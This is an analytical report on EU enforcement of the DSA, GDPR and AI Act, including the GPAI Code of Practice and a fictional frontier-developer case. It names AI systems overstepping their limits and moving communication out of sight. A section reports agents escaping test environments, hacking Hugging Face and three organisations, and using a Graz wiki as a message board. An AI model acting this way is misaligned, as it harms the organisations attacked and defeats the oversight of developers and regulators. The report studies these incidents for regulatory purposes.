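The table shows the position in early December 2026. It relies mainly on the list Peers updated on 18 October, and on the court's notices and press reports for the fines.

| Company | What it challenges | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Zalando | Designation as a very large platform | Lost in the General Court in September 2025; appeal pending |
| Amazon | Designation | Lost in the General Court in 2025; appeal and the Commission's cross-appeal pending |
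| Stripchat | Designation | Lost in the General Court in October 2026; still within the time limit for an appeal |
| Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos | Designation | Pending |
| X | Fine of €120 million | Three actions pending |
| Temu | Fine of €200 million | Appeal pending |
| AliExpress | Fine of €550 million | Announced an appeal, but no confirmation that it filed one |

Companies have so far lost every decided challenge to a designation in this table, but they have had more success on procedural grounds. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees for 2023, because the Commission had set out the method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The fees stayed in place while the Commission corrected the mistake. Technius has brought a similar challenge to Stripchat's fee, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit over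 supervisory fee applicable to Stripchat under Digital Services Act*.

Elon Musk, X.AI Holdings and two X companies filed their three actions on 16 February 2026 (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026, *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*). X.AI Holdings disputes that it belongs to a single economic unit with Musk and the other companies. It also argues that the Commission interpreted the DSA too broadly, set the fine without considering how new the alleged infringement was, and did not give adequate reasons for the amount. A court with full power to change the fines may therefore consider the earlier objection that nobody can tell why one of X's fines was €10 million higher than another.

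X's case will probably do little to clarify duties to reduce risk, because it concerns badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Temu's appeal (Tar and Crofts, 2026, *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine*) is more relevant, because the General Court may have to decide how much evidence a platform must collect about its own risks and how far to defer to the Commission on whether an assessment was diligent.

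It is less clear whether AliExpress has appealed. On the day of the fine, Nieuws.nl's *AliExpress gaat in beroep tegen EU-boete van 550 miljoen euro* (2026) reported that the company would appeal, while *AliExpress fined record €550m as EU Commission closes illegal products probe* (Tar, 2026) quoted it as saying it was "considering all available options". If the Commission notified the decision on 20 July, the time limit for an appeal expired around 30 September. New cases can take months to appear in the EU's official journal, as the X.AI Holdings case did, so the absence of a notice does not yet mean that the fine is final.

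### Complying while the appeal runs

Zalando waited 28 months from its designation to the General Court's judgment, and Stripchat waited almost 34. If X's case takes as long, the General Court will rule between April and October 2028, more than four years after the Commission opened proceedings. Either side could then appeal to the CJEU.

An appeal does not normally suspend the decision. Amazon persuaded a judge to postpone its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the CJEU overturned that order. The courts refused similar requests from Pornhub and XVideos. Stripchat lost its case after the Commission had withdrawn the site's designation, so the appeal never relieved it of the additional duties.

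Alaphilippe (2026) explains in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that a fined company can pay at once or provide a financial guarantee until its appeals end. The Commission would not tell him which option X had chosen. It also declined to publish its decision against X, partly because publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. That concern may justify withholding confidential evidence, but not the Commission's reasoning.

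Some claimants have gone to national courts instead of waiting for the Commission. Alaphilippe reports that the Dutch group Bits of Freedom won Instagram users in the Netherlands a feed that does not depend on profiling, and that German courts gave Democracy Reporting International access to X's data. Peers notes that EU case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in this way.

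### How many GDPR fines survive

There seems to be no reliable EU-wide count of the large GDPR fines that courts have cut or annulled, or that companies have not paid. In 2020, France's highest administrative court upheld the CNIL's €50 million fine against Google, while an Austrian court annulled an €18 million fine against the national postal company. The Austrian court annulled the fine because the authority had not traced the breach to a particular person, a requirement that the CJEU rejected in 2023 in *Deutsche Wohnen*.

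The German telecoms company 1&1 let callers to its hotline obtain a customer's details by giving only the customer's name and date of birth. The data protection authority fined it €9.55 million. In November 2020 the regional court in Bonn agreed that this check breached Article 32 of the GDPR, but considered the company's fault minor and cut the fine by more than 90%, to €900,000.

Any future count of fines upheld on appeal would need to state whether it measures their number or their value. If courts upheld nine fines of €20 million each and annulled one of €1 billion, 90% of the fines would survive but only about 15% of their total value. The count would also have to separate final judgments from pending appeals, because companies tend to contest the largest fines for longest and recent fines would otherwise look safer than they are.

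In Ireland, a court must confirm a GDPR fine before the DPC can collect it, so a fine under appeal can remain unpaid for years without the company having defied the regulator. By contrast, the CNIL fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting photographs of people in France, then demanded another €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it complied. An authority has little means of forcing payment from a company that has no office or assets in the EU.

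## The AI Act's mitigation duty and the Commission's powers over frontier models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of frontier models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, and most of the detail on how to do so is in the EU's Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter spells out the Article 55 duty in roughly the way the Commission's annex spells out the security duty in NIS2, but signing the Code is voluntary and each signatory sets its own limits on risk.

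### How the Code fills in Article 55

The chapter contains ten commitments. A provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will find, measure and limit systemic risks. The provider must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework and review it at least once a year.

The provider must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. For each risk, it defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability. It also sets acceptance criteria, which determine the tiers it will accept and the safeguards it will need. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do, so that the provider plans for that level before building a model that reaches it.

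Suppose a developer defines three tiers for biological weapons. A tier 1 model repeats what is in textbooks, a tier 2 model can help a beginner grow a known pathogen, and a tier 3 model can help an expert make that pathogen more dangerous. The developer decides to release a tier 2 model only if specialist testers fail to get past its filters in 200 hours. If they succeed after 50 hours, the developer may not release the model until it has improved the filters and reassessed the risk. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate what a model can do.

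The Code divides safeguards into safety mitigations, which limit what the model does, and security mitigations, which stop people from stealing it. Safety mitigations include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering questions and answers, and releasing the model to trusted users first. They must hold up under "adversarial pressure", such as attempts to bypass the model's training. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's filters. For security, the provider must specify which attackers it intends to withstand, including its own employees.

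Before release, the provider writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report contains the test results, the provider's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Once the provider learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must report it within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

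### What the Code means by "appropriate" and "state of the art"

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" measures as those "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It describes the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that frontier developers accept as best at the time.

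This definition is stricter than the one in the Kalkar case, under which the state of the art is the most effective technology on the market. By including research, the Code moves towards Kalkar's highest level, existing scientific knowledge. But it applies this standard mainly to the Framework, model evaluations and risk estimates, while safeguards only have to be appropriate. A developer may therefore need the newest method for measuring whether its model could help somebody make a nerve agent, but could still use an ordinary filter against such requests if the filter meets the developer's acceptance criteria. Article 55 also sets a higher standard for evaluations than for safeguards.

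The Code also makes the scrutiny of a model, including the detail in its documents, "proportionate to the systemic risks", so a developer's reports should become more detailed as its models improve.

| Part of the Code | What the AI Office can check fairly easily | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Whether the provider sent it on time and reviewed it within a year | Whether it is state of the art |
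| Risk tiers | Whether they are measurable and include a tier the model has not reached | Whether the thresholds are in the right place |
| Acceptance criteria | Whether the provider followed its own criteria | Whether the criteria accept too much risk |
| Safety mitigations | Whether the filters and monitoring are running | Whether they are robust enough against determined users |
| Security mitigations | Whether the provider specified the attackers it expects | Whether the protection would stop them |
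| Model Report | Whether it exists and covers the required subjects | Whether its reasoning is convincing |
| Incident reports | Whether the provider met the deadline | Whether an incident was serious enough to report |

The acceptance criteria matter most, and each provider chooses its own. The Code sets no maximum tolerable probability of mass casualties, so two developers could follow it faithfully and accept very different risks.

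### The study on Commitment 8

Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the EU's Publications Office released on 28 October 2026, studies this commitment and shows how lawyers may interpret the Code. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee the risk, the head of research own it, a chief risk officer provide support and monitoring, and the internal auditors provide assurance.

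If a provider's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test, the AI Office could use this structure to ask who had approved the test environment, who should have noticed the escape and who had checked the controls. If the provider had given all these jobs to the head of research, nobody independent would have checked the controls.

The study interprets the Code much as a court interprets a law, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each measure. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have a practical effect. These could conflict in a small company, where proportionality would favour letting one person hold several roles and *effet utile* would favour keeping the auditor separate. The study then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical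 industries and ends with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires a healthy "risk culture". An inspector would find a culture much harder to measure than the size of a safety team. The study does not bind the courts, and a provider could organise its responsibilities differently if it had good reasons. But a company that ignored the checklist could expect questions based on it.

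### What signing changes

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

A provider that signs the Code must still comply with Article 55 and uses the Code to demonstrate that it does. The Code does not create a presumption of compliance, whereas a harmonised EU standard would for the duties it covers. Signing helps in practice because the Commission will focus on whether a signatory follows the Code, according to its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, and may take that into account when it sets a fine.

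A provider that has not signed the Code must show that its own measures are adequate. Under the same guidelines, it can do this with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's, and it should expect more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about its methods. Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters another way. The Code is therefore likely to be the benchmark even for companies that reject it.

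PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that enforcement against models released before August 2025 starts only in August 2027. This delay should matter little for frontier developers, which release new models several times a year.

### Requests for information and model evaluations

The AI Office still prefers to start with informal technical compliance dialogues with providers, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". The Commission said before August 2026 that it would intensify these dialogues, and it can use its formal powers if they fall short.

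| Provision | What the Commission can do | What it needs first | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline | Several requests since August |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with outside experts if necessary | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | None |
| Article 93(1) | Request measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern | None |
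| Article 93(1) | Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A finding that this is necessary and appropriate | None |
| Article 93(3) | Make a provider's commitments binding | A structured dialogue in which the provider offers them | None |

According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, however, reports that the Commission would first send a new request and fine the company only if that also went unanswered.

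Outsiders can also prompt the Commission to act. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk by a simple majority vote. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model and request measures, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes two further channels. Employees can report a model provider anonymously, and companies that build on somebody else's model can file a complaint under their own name. The public complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties.

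If the Commission does not have enough information about a model, it can test the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission may ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that runs it, and as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot frustrate the tests by slowing the model down. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's access, because a provider could otherwise read the test questions and train the model to pass them.

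The Commission can appoint outside experts, and must consider whether they had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert. These rules are stricter than those for auditors under the DSA, whom the platform chooses and pays. But few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and many of them have worked for the developers, so interpreting independence strictly could leave the Commission short of experts.

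Staff numbers could also limit evaluations. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the AI Office has around 125 employees, who also handle other parts of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

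Access to models may be a harder problem. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing after US export control orders, and that an EU official thought this could happen again. Article 101 allows a fine for refusing access, but a provider could answer that US law prevented it from complying.

### Mitigation, recall and binding commitments

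Article 93 contains the Commission's strongest powers, and its wording makes them harder to use for Article 55 than for the Act's other duties on model providers. As enacted in 2024, it lets the Commission request "appropriate measures" to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover such matters as documentation and copyright, but not with Article 55. To request mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model under Article 92 and find a serious and substantiated concern, so even a large set of worrying documents would not be enough without that evaluation.

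The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no such condition, so as the text is written, the Commission could take a model off the market more easily than it could order a better filter. The Commission would still have to show that the step was necessary, and a court would probably find a recall disproportionate if the Commission had never tested the model or tried a milder measure.

A provider can avoid a dispute by offering, during a structured dialogue, commitments to reduce the risk. Article 93(3) lets the Commission make these commitments binding and close the matter, as it did under the DSA with AliExpress and TikTok Lite. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if it gave misleading information or if the systemic risk changes significantly. The last condition is useful for frontier AI, where a provider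 may promise safeguards for one model and release a much more capable one six months later.

Article 94 gives providers procedural rights, which the implementing regulation sets out in more detail. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

- **Interim measures:** In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, and can even keep a model off the market, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.
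- **Reply:** A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.
- **Access to the file:** The provider can see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. Outside lawyers and technical experts may read confidential documents that the provider's own staff may not.
- **Time limits:** The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years, not counting time in court.

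A single incident in July 2026 could therefore lead to a fine as late as July 2031, or July 2036 if the Commission kept taking steps in the case. The regulation also sets limitation periods for periodic penalty payments, but the Act does not expressly grant the power to impose them, and an implementing regulation cannot create that power.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used these powers on 24 August 2026, the date given by Mätzler, who works with the recipients of the requests. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

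The Commission sent two sets of requests. The first asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security. EU tech commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how they prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions correspond closely to the Code's security, evaluation and monitoring measures. The second set went to more than 30 companies that, according to Mondaq, had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission required them to provide these summaries and explain how they comply with copyright rules.

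The Commission published no list of recipients. Virkkunen said it had not written to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some. In mid-September it was still unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received a formal request (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 14 October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

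### The response to the agent incidents

By then the two companies' agents had caused several incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests, because a configuration error had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the real internet. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that Claude used fairly simple techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

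On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order. Cornelißen quotes him as adding that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. This was a warning, not a decision, and the Commission had not yet announced an evaluation of either company's models. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that on 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control.

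Incident reporting was an early point of friction. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. If the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code gave OpenAI five days from learning of its model's involvement to report it, so the report's date would show whether OpenAI had kept its commitment. OpenAI could argue that leaving messages on a wiki was not serious enough to report.

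In November Virkkunen said in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had therefore sent both companies more questions on Friday 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. KultureGeek reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since, and dates the replies to 24 November.

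On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg dates the questions about the incidents to October, but Virkkunen's date is more likely to be right because she was describing a letter sent three days earlier.

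### Whether the Act covers testing

Both companies could argue that the AI Act did not apply, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, have complained that this leaves Europeans "unprotected". Regnier answered that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave a slightly different account, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

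The official's version has a weakness, because reducing a risk means taking precautions before anything happens. If the duty begins only when a model escapes, the Commission can criticise the company's response but will struggle to fault the company for a badly isolated test environment. A provider's lawyers would press this point, and could add that the exemption contains no exception for tests that go wrong.

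The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Both companies already had frontier models on the market and had signed a Code that covers a model's whole lifecycle. The Commission could say that such a provider has a continuing duty to manage risk, including the risk of losing control of its tests. The exemption would not help a company that was testing a model it had already released, because Article 2(8) covers only activity before release. The Commission has asked which models were involved, and the answer could determine how much of the case survives.

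## Applying the precedents to a frontier AI provider

No authority has yet published a decision on whether a frontier developer did enough to reduce systemic risk, so this section applies the precedents to an invented case. Larkfield is a fictional AI developer with an annual turnover of €4 billion and no parent company. It has signed the Code of Practice.

- **Model:** On 1 September 2026 Larkfield released a model that can help a beginner grow a known pathogen.
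- **Framework:** Its published safety framework allows such a release only if specialist testers fail to get past the filters in 200 hours. It also promises that staff will read every conversation the filters flag within 24 hours.
- **Safeguards:** Larkfield trained the model to refuse dangerous requests about biology, and it filters both questions and answers.
- **Monitoring:** The filters flag 2,000 conversations a day. Six reviewers can each read 50, or 300 in total.
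- **Incident:** In November a man with no scientific training used the model through another company's study app. He grew a bacterium in his flat, and two neighbours fell seriously ill but recovered. The filters had flagged nine of his conversations over three weeks, and nobody had read them. Larkfield told the AI Office 12 days after learning of the incident, within the Code's 15-day limit.

For each question, the table gives one answer that would probably hold up and one that would probably fail. Some answers add facts that the list doesn't specify.

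| Question | Defensible answer | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the duty require? | Reducing the risk to a level Larkfield could justify, including misuse through other companies' apps | "The app's developer let him in" |
| What was the state of the art? | A dated comparison with competitors' filters and recent research, updated after the release | "Our filters were as good as most" |
| What does the incident prove? | An account, based on logs, of how the man got through and whether testers had tried his method | "It was one user in 50 million" |
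| Did the risk assessment use Larkfield's own evidence? | Tests of the released model, with its filters on, through the route that app developers use | A summary of published studies and tests of an older model |
| Did the controls work as described? | Larkfield had noticed the backlog in September, told the AI Office and started hiring | The framework still promised a review within 24 hours |
| Did the resources match the task? | Software ranked the flags, and regular checks of the unread ones found almost nothing dangerous | "We have a dedicated team of experts" |
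| What fine could follow? | Perhaps none, because careful records make negligence hard to establish | A large one, because a manager saw the backlog and refused to hire |

### The duty and the state of the art

Article 55 covers risks from a model's use, as the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* confirms. This includes use through another developer's app, so that developer's mistakes do not release Larkfield from its duty. The CJEU reasoned similarly when it held that hackers' guilt does not excuse a controller whose own violation made the attack possible.

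Signing the Code does not prove that Larkfield complied with Article 55. Article 55(2) reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) both describe compliance with the Code as creating one. The Code requires a framework that keeps systemic risks "acceptable", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Larkfield itself decided what was acceptable. The AI Office can therefore ask whether Larkfield followed its own criteria and whether those criteria were reasonable.

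It is also unclear how good the filters had to be. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) treats "appropriate" cybersecurity, the Act's standard for high-risk AI systems, as weaker than the state of the art. But under a principle in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk. Larkfield would struggle to defend an ordinary filter under that exception, because its own tests showed that the model could help a beginner.

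Larkfield could not have called its basic safeguards experimental, because *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to regulate frontier AI, had already listed filters, review of usage logs, limits on access and readiness to withdraw a model quickly. Matching competitors would not be enough for the framework either. METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, interprets the Code as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practice.

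The date matters more for newer techniques. Suppose a competitor published a paper in mid-October on a filter that checks all of a user's conversations together and would have detected the man's pattern. Larkfield could not have installed it on 1 September, but its duty continued after the release. If it read the paper in October and had begun testing the method by November, it would have a good defence. If the AI Office relied on a paper from December, it would be judging with hindsight, much as the ICO did when it cited a list of weaknesses published after the British Airways attack had ended.

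### The incident and the risk assessment

The CJEU held in the Bulgarian case that a breach does not by itself prove inadequate security. That judgment concerned the GDPR, but its reasoning also suits a duty to mitigate risk. The Commission would also have to prove the infringement before it could impose a fine. Larkfield should still not argue that only one user in 50 million caused harm, because a low failure rate is not reassuring when a single failure can kill. Logs would be much more useful, because they would show whether the man needed an elaborate trick or simply asked.

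In the Temu case, the Commission objected to a risk assessment that relied on general information about the industry. Larkfield's assessment would have the same weakness if it relied on published studies of what older models can do. Its 200-hour test is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out occasional breaks. If testers break the filters at a steady rate of *r* times an hour, the chance of no break in 200 hours is e^(−200*r*). That chance is still 5% when *r* is 0.015, or one break every 67 hours. At that rate, people with the same skill could succeed about 15 times in 1,000 hours of trying to misuse the model.

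A careful assessment would state this limit and explain how Larkfield expected to catch the people who got through. Larkfield would have to rely on its monitoring for that. The ICO accepted Snap's assessment of its chatbot, which recorded a remaining risk, so admitting one would not necessarily make Larkfield's assessment unacceptable.

### Controls and staff

Larkfield is weakest here. It promised to read every flagged conversation within 24 hours but read 15% of them. The AI Office could establish this from the framework, the number of flags and the staff rota, without an opinion on microbiology. The precedents are similar. British Airways' policy required a second login step for all remote access, but 13 applications lacked it. AliExpress had too few moderators, and shops it had penalised kept trading.

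Cost is a weak reason for Larkfield to leave flags unread. Reading them all would take 40 reviewers, 34 more than it has now. At €100,000 each, the extra reviewers would cost €3.4 million a year, less than 0.1% of turnover. Larkfield could instead make the filters less sensitive, so that they flagged only the 300 conversations a day its current staff can read, but more dangerous conversations would then go unnoticed.

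Ranking the flags is a better defence if Larkfield checks that the ranking works. Suppose it takes a random sample of 100 of the 1,700 unread conversations and finds nothing dangerous. Up to 3% of the unread conversations could still be dangerous, or about 50 a day. If it also found nothing dangerous in a sample of 5,000, collected over several days, that upper limit would fall to about one a day.

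### The fine

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of turnover, which is €120 million for this provider. The Commission does not seem to have published a method for calculating fines under the AI Act. The table uses the EDPB's bands for GDPR fines, which do not bind the Commission here, and assumes a 20% reduction for prompt reporting and the newness of the law. The Commission has already counted the DSA's newness in a company's favour.

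| Finding | Share of the maximum | Starting amount | After the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium seriousness: Larkfield noticed the backlog but corrected it slowly | 10% | €12 million | €9.6 million |
| High seriousness: Larkfield knew of the backlog and ignored it | 30% | €36 million | €28.8 million |

The higher fine would cost more than eight years' pay for the missing reviewers. But Larkfield would still expect to save money by not hiring them if it thought the chance of such a fine in any year was below about 12%.

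### Where the comparison breaks down

Authorities have seen enough data breaches to compare one company's controls with many others', but they have almost no such record for biological misuse of AI. Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance each year of helping to cause a million deaths. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. If the true chance is 100 times higher, the expected toll is 1,000 a year, but ten years without a catastrophe would still be about 99% likely, so a decade of experience would do little to reveal the error. The precedents on checking a company's records and promises therefore apply better to frontier AI than those on how much protection is enough.

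The DSA decisions also concern different harms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out that the Code's list of specified risks barely mentions fundamental rights and overlaps with the DSA mainly on manipulation. The Commission can reuse its method of comparing staff with workload, but the number of unsafe chargers on a marketplace doesn't help it decide how many dangerous biology answers are too many.

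The definition of the state of the art is also a poor fit for frontier AI. A developer may build a filter for its own model and never sell it, so under the Kalkar definition Larkfield could argue that a competitor's filter was not on the market. The Code's broader definition weakens that defence, but it is hard for the AI Office to apply because only a few companies know how well the newest methods work. Methods also change quickly. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers had mostly used human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, while new research suggested that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better.

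Cases take too long for an order about a particular model to be of much use. If the Commission opened proceedings against Larkfield in January 2027 and took about two years, as in the earlier cases, it would decide in early 2029, when few people would still use the model. An order to improve that model's filters would then achieve almost nothing, but an order to test every new model through the route that app developers use would still help.

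Harm through third parties is harder to trace than a data breach, because each company may see only some of the warning signs. The study app's operator might know that the man had asked about renting laboratory equipment, while Larkfield saw only his biology questions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of the AI Act, arguing that separate rules for an AI system and the platform around it can miss harm the two cause together.

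A blocked user may also turn to a tool that Article 55 does not cover. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, appears to fall outside the systemic-risk category. Its developer would then have no duty under Article 55 to restrict access.

Finally, the AI Act gives one body the decision on frontier models. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this may avoid the GDPR's inconsistent national enforcement. But one of Zhou's examples also shows why it helps if other regulators can challenge a decision. Ireland's DPC had provisionally accepted that Meta could rely on its contract with users to process their data for personalised advertising. Other authorities objected, the EDPB overruled the DPC, and Meta was fined €390 million. If the AI Office were too lenient with Larkfield,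 no other regulator could overrule it in the same way. Because the Commission also promotes European AI development, its critics will suspect leniency even where its reasons are good. Publishing those reasons would help. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *AI Act alignment will require lessons learned from GDPR, Irish regulator says*, the Irish deputy commissioner Cian O'Brien has said that guidance, cooperation between regulators and CJEU judgments will be key to enforcing the new digital laws consistently.

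### Open standards or specific rules

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies whether 200 hours of testing is enough. Researchers disagree about whether the law should settle such questions.

Schuett and colleagues argue in detail for starting with principles. They would require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level and, for now, let them choose most of the methods. The risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new, so a specific rule could miss the real danger or burden developers without reducing risk. Developers also employ many of the leading safety researchers, and prescribing today's method would give them less reason to invent a better one. For misuse, Schuett and colleagues recommend that standards bodies set targets instead of choosing safeguards. A standard might require Larkfield's filters to withstand a set amount of attack by experts without specifying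 how to build them.

The argument depends on close supervision. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, and they want regulators and independent third parties to check how developers apply the principles. They suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices, and they call for regulators to build expertise urgently. The AI Office probably has too few staff to supervise that closely yet. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends a similar approach for the UK, likewise with a regulator that can adapt the rules as the technology changes.

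The strongest argument against open standards is that they are enforced too late. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) found it unclear what a regulator would have to show under a draft of the AI Act to prove that a developer had failed to mitigate risk. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an authority need only show that a developer trained a model on personal data without a legal basis. The paper also noted that many of the largest GDPR fines were for data breaches, which the previous directive already covered. Regulators may therefore be slow to enforce unfamiliar duties, and a company can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

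Principles do not always adapt well, either. G'sell (2025) argues in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* that the GDPR's provisions on accuracy and erasure have proved difficult, if not impossible, to apply to generative AI, and that national authorities have diverged as a result. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) compares AI with nuclear safety, where specific rules control access to materials and the running of plants because acting after a disaster may be too late. It favours technology-specific rules only where technology-neutral ones are impossible or impractical.

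The nuclear comparison supports both sides, since the open standard in the Kalkar case also applied to a nuclear reactor. A statute can set an open duty while an agency writes detailed technical rules that are easier to update, and the Code could come to supply those rules. Opinions differ on whether it already does. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) says that the Code turns high-level requirements into concrete standards. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds too little practical guidance on how to make a risk management system work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that existing regulations generally require companies to have a safety policy but contain few substantive standards for auditing it.

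Larkfield's case gives each of these views some support. The Code calls for the company to define measurable risk tiers and report the incident within 15 days, but it doesn't specify whether six reviewers are enough. Lawyers who specialise in the Act expect this kind of dispute. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on it, said that many of its most important provisions on frontier AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026)).

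The disagreement is partly about timing, because Schuett and colleagues expect more rules as best practices emerge and think some are already possible, such as rules on what developers must report about their models. Larkfield's failures suggest that the EU could also require developers to keep logs for a minimum period, test safeguards on every route to the model and report monitoring backlogs. None of these rules would tie developers to a particular filter, and the EU should leave that choice open for now. Even simple rules need care. For example, a duty to read every flagged conversation within a day would favour a developer whose filters flag very little.

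### What the precedents predict

The confidence levels in this table are judgements based on a few cases, mostly under other laws. Each prediction is about the first case of its kind, so it will remain untested until the Commission acts.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
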